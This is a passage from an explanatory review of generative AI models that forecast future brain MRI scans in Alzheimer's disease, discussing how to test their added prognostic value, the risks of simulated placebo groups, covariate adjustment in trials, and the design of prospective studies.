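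Real MRI scans improve diagnostic models more for some people than for others. *AT-Attn* (2026) compared a diagnostic model that used MRI and clinical data with a matched version that used clinical data alone. The clearest gains came in people who already had dementia at the first visit and so no longer needed a forecast of dementia risk. If real scans add less at earlier stages, it will be hard for generated scans to improve risk assessment there.

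To measure what a forecast adds, researchers would build three versions of the risk model. The first would use age, cognitive scores and blood tests, the second would add volumes from the baseline scan, and the third would add the forecast. Comparing the second and third versions in people whose data were not used to build any of the models would show the forecast's added value. The comparison should include the c-index, calibration and the number of people whose risk crosses the treatment threshold. If the forecast moves 30 people in 1,000 above the threshold and only 3 of them develop dementia, most of the resulting treatment is unnecessary.

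No published test of BrLP or Latent Drift follows these steps. The regression in BrLP's trial study came closest, but it included diagnosis without cognitive scores or blood tests. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, a review from December 2025, still describes combining images with clinical variables as a challenge for prognosis. The improvements it lists for forecasting models are mainly smaller errors in predicted brain volumes.

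### Simulated control groups

A simulated placebo group has to be right on average, because any average error in the forecasts goes straight into the estimated benefit of the drug:

$$\text{estimated benefit} = \text{true benefit} + \text{average error of the forecast loss}.$$

The error can be large enough to distort a trial's result. On *AD-DAE*'s test data, BrLP forecast 12.2% hippocampal shrinkage where the real average was 9.1%. If a trial gave similar patients an ineffective drug and used such forecasts in place of a placebo group, the drug would appear to slow shrinkage by about a quarter. If BrLP instead underestimates progression, as Puglisi and colleagues suspect, an effective drug could look ineffective.

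Recruiting more patients doesn't help, because it narrows the margin of error around the wrong answer. A real placebo group avoids the problem because the treated and placebo groups have the same scanners, visits and selection of volunteers.

Forecasts could be useful in a randomised trial without replacing any participants. Researchers would forecast each participant's decline before treatment starts and adjust the results for it. If the forecasts have a correlation $\rho$ with the actual outcomes, the adjustment multiplies the unexplained variance by $1 - \rho^2$, so a correlation of 0.5 would allow a trial with about 25% fewer participants. Biased forecasts would reduce precision somewhat but would not create a false treatment effect, because participants are assigned to treatment at random. An ordinary regression could also supply the forecasts, and the trial-selection results suggest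 it might do so better.

SYNTHIA, the European project on synthetic control arms, plans to use genetic data, blood and spinal fluid tests, and cognitive scores as well as scans. This is sensible because a trial also has to measure how patients think and function.

### What a prospective study would involve

All the tests of forecasts described so far used archived scans, so researchers could see the outcomes while adjusting their models. A prospective study would fix the model before the outcomes were known. Several memory clinics would enrol every eligible patient without dementia, store each forecast and risk estimate, and follow the patients for about four years. People who decline fast are more likely to miss a follow-up scan, so the researchers would also need diagnoses from medical records.

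The number of patients a study needs depends on how many progress to dementia. To observe 100 new cases, it would need about 310 people if 32% progressed and about 1,430 if 7% did. The model would probably be obsolete by the end of a four-year study, but the clinics could store the baseline scans and run newer models on them, as long as nobody building those models had seen the outcomes.

A generated scan could be accurate without helping anyone. To test whether it helps, researchers could randomly assign doctors to see the usual clinical information alone, that information with predicted volumes as numbers, or that information with the generated scan. Comparing the last two groups would isolate the effect of the image. A lifelike image might help a doctor notice an unusual pattern, or it might make a doubtful prediction too convincing. The study would have to record wrong decisions as well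 as right ones, and how patients react to seeing brain changes that may never happen.

Karlsson and colleagues call for prospective studies of synthetic tau scans in clinical practice, and generated future scans need such studies at least as much. Dhinagar, Thomopoulos and Thompson (2025), in *Generative AI improves MRI‐based Detection of Alzheimer’s Disease*, report that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first AI tool for predicting Alzheimer's progression from MRI in January 2024. That approval is not evidence that generated scans improve the prediction, because a tool can predict progression without generating a future scan.
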